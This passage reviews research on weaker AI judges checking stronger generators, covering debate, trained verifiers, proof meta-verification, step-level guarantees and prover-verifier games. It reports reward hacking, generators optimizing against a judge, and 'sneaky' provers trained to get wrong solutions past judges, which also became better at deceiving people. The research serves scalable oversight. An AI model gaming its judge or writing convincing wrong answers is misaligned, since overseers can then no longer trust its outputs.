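The judges were scored with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The judge with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.30 would have a macro-F1 of 0.75 on a generator that is right 60% of the time. The table gives the share of problems each model solved alone and the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate.

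| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges and made no significant difference to the other two. The first result depends partly on how the judge's instructions are worded. With simpler instructions, the gain was 7.3 points.

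For the three judges that improved, the FPR fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed roughly the same. If the example judge's FPR fell from 0.30 to 0.20, precision after filtering would rise from 0.80 to 0.86.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic has to be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the answer. Being better at checking answers than at writing them isn't enough, since this was true of every strong model in the study, including the two whose criticism didn't help. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than one point better.

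Second, the judge has to check the criticism instead of trusting it. The researchers reviewed the judges' written reasoning and counted how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done its own verification. The three judges that improved did so at least 78% of the time, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic. With one, it had two opinions to compare and mostly stopped looking at the code, and the rate fell to 16–31%.

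Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the study can't show how much each one matters. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. Even so, a developer can test both conditions on a few hundred gold-labelled answers before relying on a critic.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairs, letting the two sides reply to each other left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. A single critique is therefore a substitute for a full debate that uses less computation, at least for labeling answers. Replacing the critic with a second advocate for the answer didn't help in the two pairs where the researchers tried it, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gains.

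The successful judges came within three points of their critics' accuracy, so the weak judge was relying on the skill of a model as strong as the generator. Developers could use the critic's verdict directly, but one reason to keep the judge is that it can check specific objections, which offers some protection if the critic is unreliable. However, the critics in this study had no incentive to mislead, and a critic that is the same model as the generator may overlook the same mistakes.

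The study measured verdicts but did not train a generator on them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained a generator against a weaker judge and concluded that debate makes reward hacking less severe.

Critiques can also help human judges. Elasky and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in model-written code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). The critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist, which could lead a person to reject good work and so lower the TPR. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write outputs that are harder to criticize, but also write better critiques. Whether critiques remain effective as the generator and critic both improve depends on which effect is larger.

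More recently, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that people may use arguments better than weak models do. Its negative result for AI judges resembles the results for the two unsuccessful pairs, but the three successful pairs show that it doesn't hold for every weaker model.

Critics can also expose mistakes in the gold labels. While running debates on another programming benchmark, Elasky and colleagues found tests that didn't match the written task and compiled a corrected version.

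### Training the judge with worked solutions

Gold verdicts can teach a judge that an answer is wrong, but not where the mistake is. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses this by training the judge to imitate a better-informed copy of itself. The copy is given a reference solution along with the generator's attempt, so it can find the mistake by comparing the two. From the attempt alone, the judge learns to predict the copy's output token by token. It also gets a reward for correct verdicts. After training, it works without reference solutions.

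The researchers had the judge either accept a solution or reject it with comments. The generator then revised rejected solutions, for up to 20 rounds. This goes beyond curation, because the comments influence what the generator writes. In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B was both generator and judge, so the two were equally strong.

They also tried judges with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on the 8-billion-parameter generator. The problems were maths questions that the generator usually failed, and the table gives its accuracy after the final round.

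| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, untrained | 20.6% |
| 8 billion, trained | 27.4% |
| 4 billion, trained | 26.4% |
| 1.7 billion, trained | 21.7% |

A trained judge half the generator's size was almost as useful as one of the same size. Before training, neither small judge did better than the untrained 8-billion-parameter one.

Revising a solution until a judge accepts it optimizes against that judge, even without updating the generator. With the untrained judge, scores rose from round to round while accuracy stalled. The trained judge was less likely to accept a wrong answer. When both judges had accepted the same share of solutions, the trained judge's precision was about three to five times the untrained judge's.

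Simpler ways of training the judge were much less effective. Rewarding it only for correct verdicts helped slightly, and fine-tuning it on the informed copy's comments didn't help at all. Wu and Raghunathan think the fine-tuned judge failed because it had learned from text it would not have written itself, and performed poorly once its own wording diverged from that text.

They then trained the generator inside the loop, starting from a version that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The judge wrote comments, but the reward came from the answer key. This training improved even the generator's first attempts with no judge present, raising accuracy from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest ones. More of the ordinary training produced no gain.

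The trained judge accounts for only part of the improvement. Averaged over both sets of problems, the generator's first-attempt accuracy was 23.7% before this training, 29.8% after it practiced with comments it wrote itself, without training as a judge, and 31.2% after it practiced with the trained judge's comments. The study is therefore good evidence that a small judge can learn to recognize a larger model's mistakes, but it doesn't show that such a judge's verdicts could replace the answer key.

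### Training a judge of written proofs

A proof can't be graded by comparing a final answer with an answer key, because the reasoning itself has to be checked. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and judges them. Its developers first trained a judge to find problems in proofs. Such a judge can support a low mark with problems that don't exist, so a second check, called meta-verification, assesses whether the reported problems are real. The developers then rewarded the generator for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them.

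As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to judge. The developers responded by using more computation for judging, and used the results to label new proofs automatically and train the judge further. This retraining addresses the main weakness of a fixed judge, which falls behind as the generator learns. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) cite the model as an example of learned judges contributing to gold-medal performance on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

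One model is both judge and generator in this system, so the judge isn't weaker. People were also involved at the start. According to Wu and Raghunathan, the meta-verification relied on human ratings of the judge's feedback. The later labels came from repeated automatic judging, which can filter out random errors but would tend to confirm a mistake the judge makes consistently.

Meta-verification may also be hard to transfer. Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar approach in their own loop, and it had little effect. They used GPT-5.2 because they didn't have access to the original meta-verifier, so this was not a direct test of DeepSeek's method.

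### What a step-by-step judge can guarantee

Balcan and colleagues ask how good a generator could become with a judge that checks each step of its reasoning. They assume that whenever the steps so far are correct, the generator writes a correct next step with probability at least α. Its chance of getting all L steps right in one attempt may then be as low as α^L, which is about 0.1% for ten steps with α = 0.5.

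With a perfect judge, the generator could try each step up to ten times and continue from the first attempt the judge accepts. It would then complete all ten steps correctly about 99% of the time.

An imperfect judge's false positives accumulate because every later step builds on the mistake. Suppose half of the generator's candidate steps are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct steps and 30% of the incorrect ones. About 73% of accepted steps would then be correct, so only about 4% of ten-step solutions would be entirely correct. If the judge accepted only 1% of incorrect steps, about 88% of ten-step solutions would be entirely correct. Accepting fewer correct steps mainly means that the generator needs more attempts per step.

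Training a judge never to accept a wrong step can take far more examples than training one that may sometimes do so. Balcan and colleagues treat learning as a search through a set of candidate rules, one of which is correct. If the judge follows the majority of the rules that still fit the evidence, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,024 candidates it makes at most ten mistakes. A judge that may never accept a wrong step has to reject a step whenever any remaining rule would reject it. In the worst case, it makes 1,023 mistakes, all of them false negatives.

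Allowing a few false positives can remove most of this cost. In the worst case, each rule rejects only one solution, and no two rules reject the same one. A judge that accepts everything until its first mistake learns from that mistake which solution is wrong, and therefore which rule is right.

Their main theorem combines the learned judge with the generator to make a system that either gives a solution or replies "I don't know". Let γ be the share of problems on which the generator meets the condition on α. Let ε_s and ε_c be bounds that depend on how often the judge accepts wrong steps and rejects correct ones while learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system gives a wrong solution on at most a share ε_s of problems, and says "I don't know" on at most

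(1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ.

If γ is 0.90, ε_c is 0.05, and ε_s and δ are both 0.01, the system is wrong at most 1% of the time and gives up at most 17% of the time.

The judge has to learn from solutions written in response to its own verdicts. Balcan and colleagues construct an example in which a generator behaves well until the judge wrongly rejects a correct step, then starts proposing a particular wrong step. A judge trained only on the generator's conversations with a perfect judge would never have encountered that mistake. This supports retraining a judge on the current generator's outputs, as Singh and colleagues did.

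The theorem doesn't require the judge to be able to write the steps, so the judge can remain weaker than the generator. But it does require one of the candidate rules to be exactly right, and an expert to mark the first wrong step in the solutions used for training. If each problem has only a few correct solutions, a complete list of them can replace the expert. The generator is not trained, so the theorem doesn't cover a generator that learns to exploit the judge.

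### Making the outputs easier to check

Developers can also leave the judge weak and train the generator to write solutions that the judge can follow. Kirchner and colleagues try to do this with prover–verifier games, in which the generator, or prover, plays one of two roles. A "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the judge accepts, and a "sneaky" prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that the judge accepts.

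The sneaky prover searched for the judge's weaknesses, and the researchers then retrained the judge to predict which solutions were correct. Over repeated rounds, the judge became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate.

The judge stays smaller than the generator throughout, so this is one of the few remedies designed for a weaker judge. Rewarding the provers and retraining the judge both require the answer key, so developers can't apply the method directly to questions that nobody can answer. Provers trained this way might still write clearly when answering those questions.

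The effect carried over from small models to people. As training progressed, people working under a time limit became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The same process that makes a generator easier to check can therefore produce one that is better at deceiving people.
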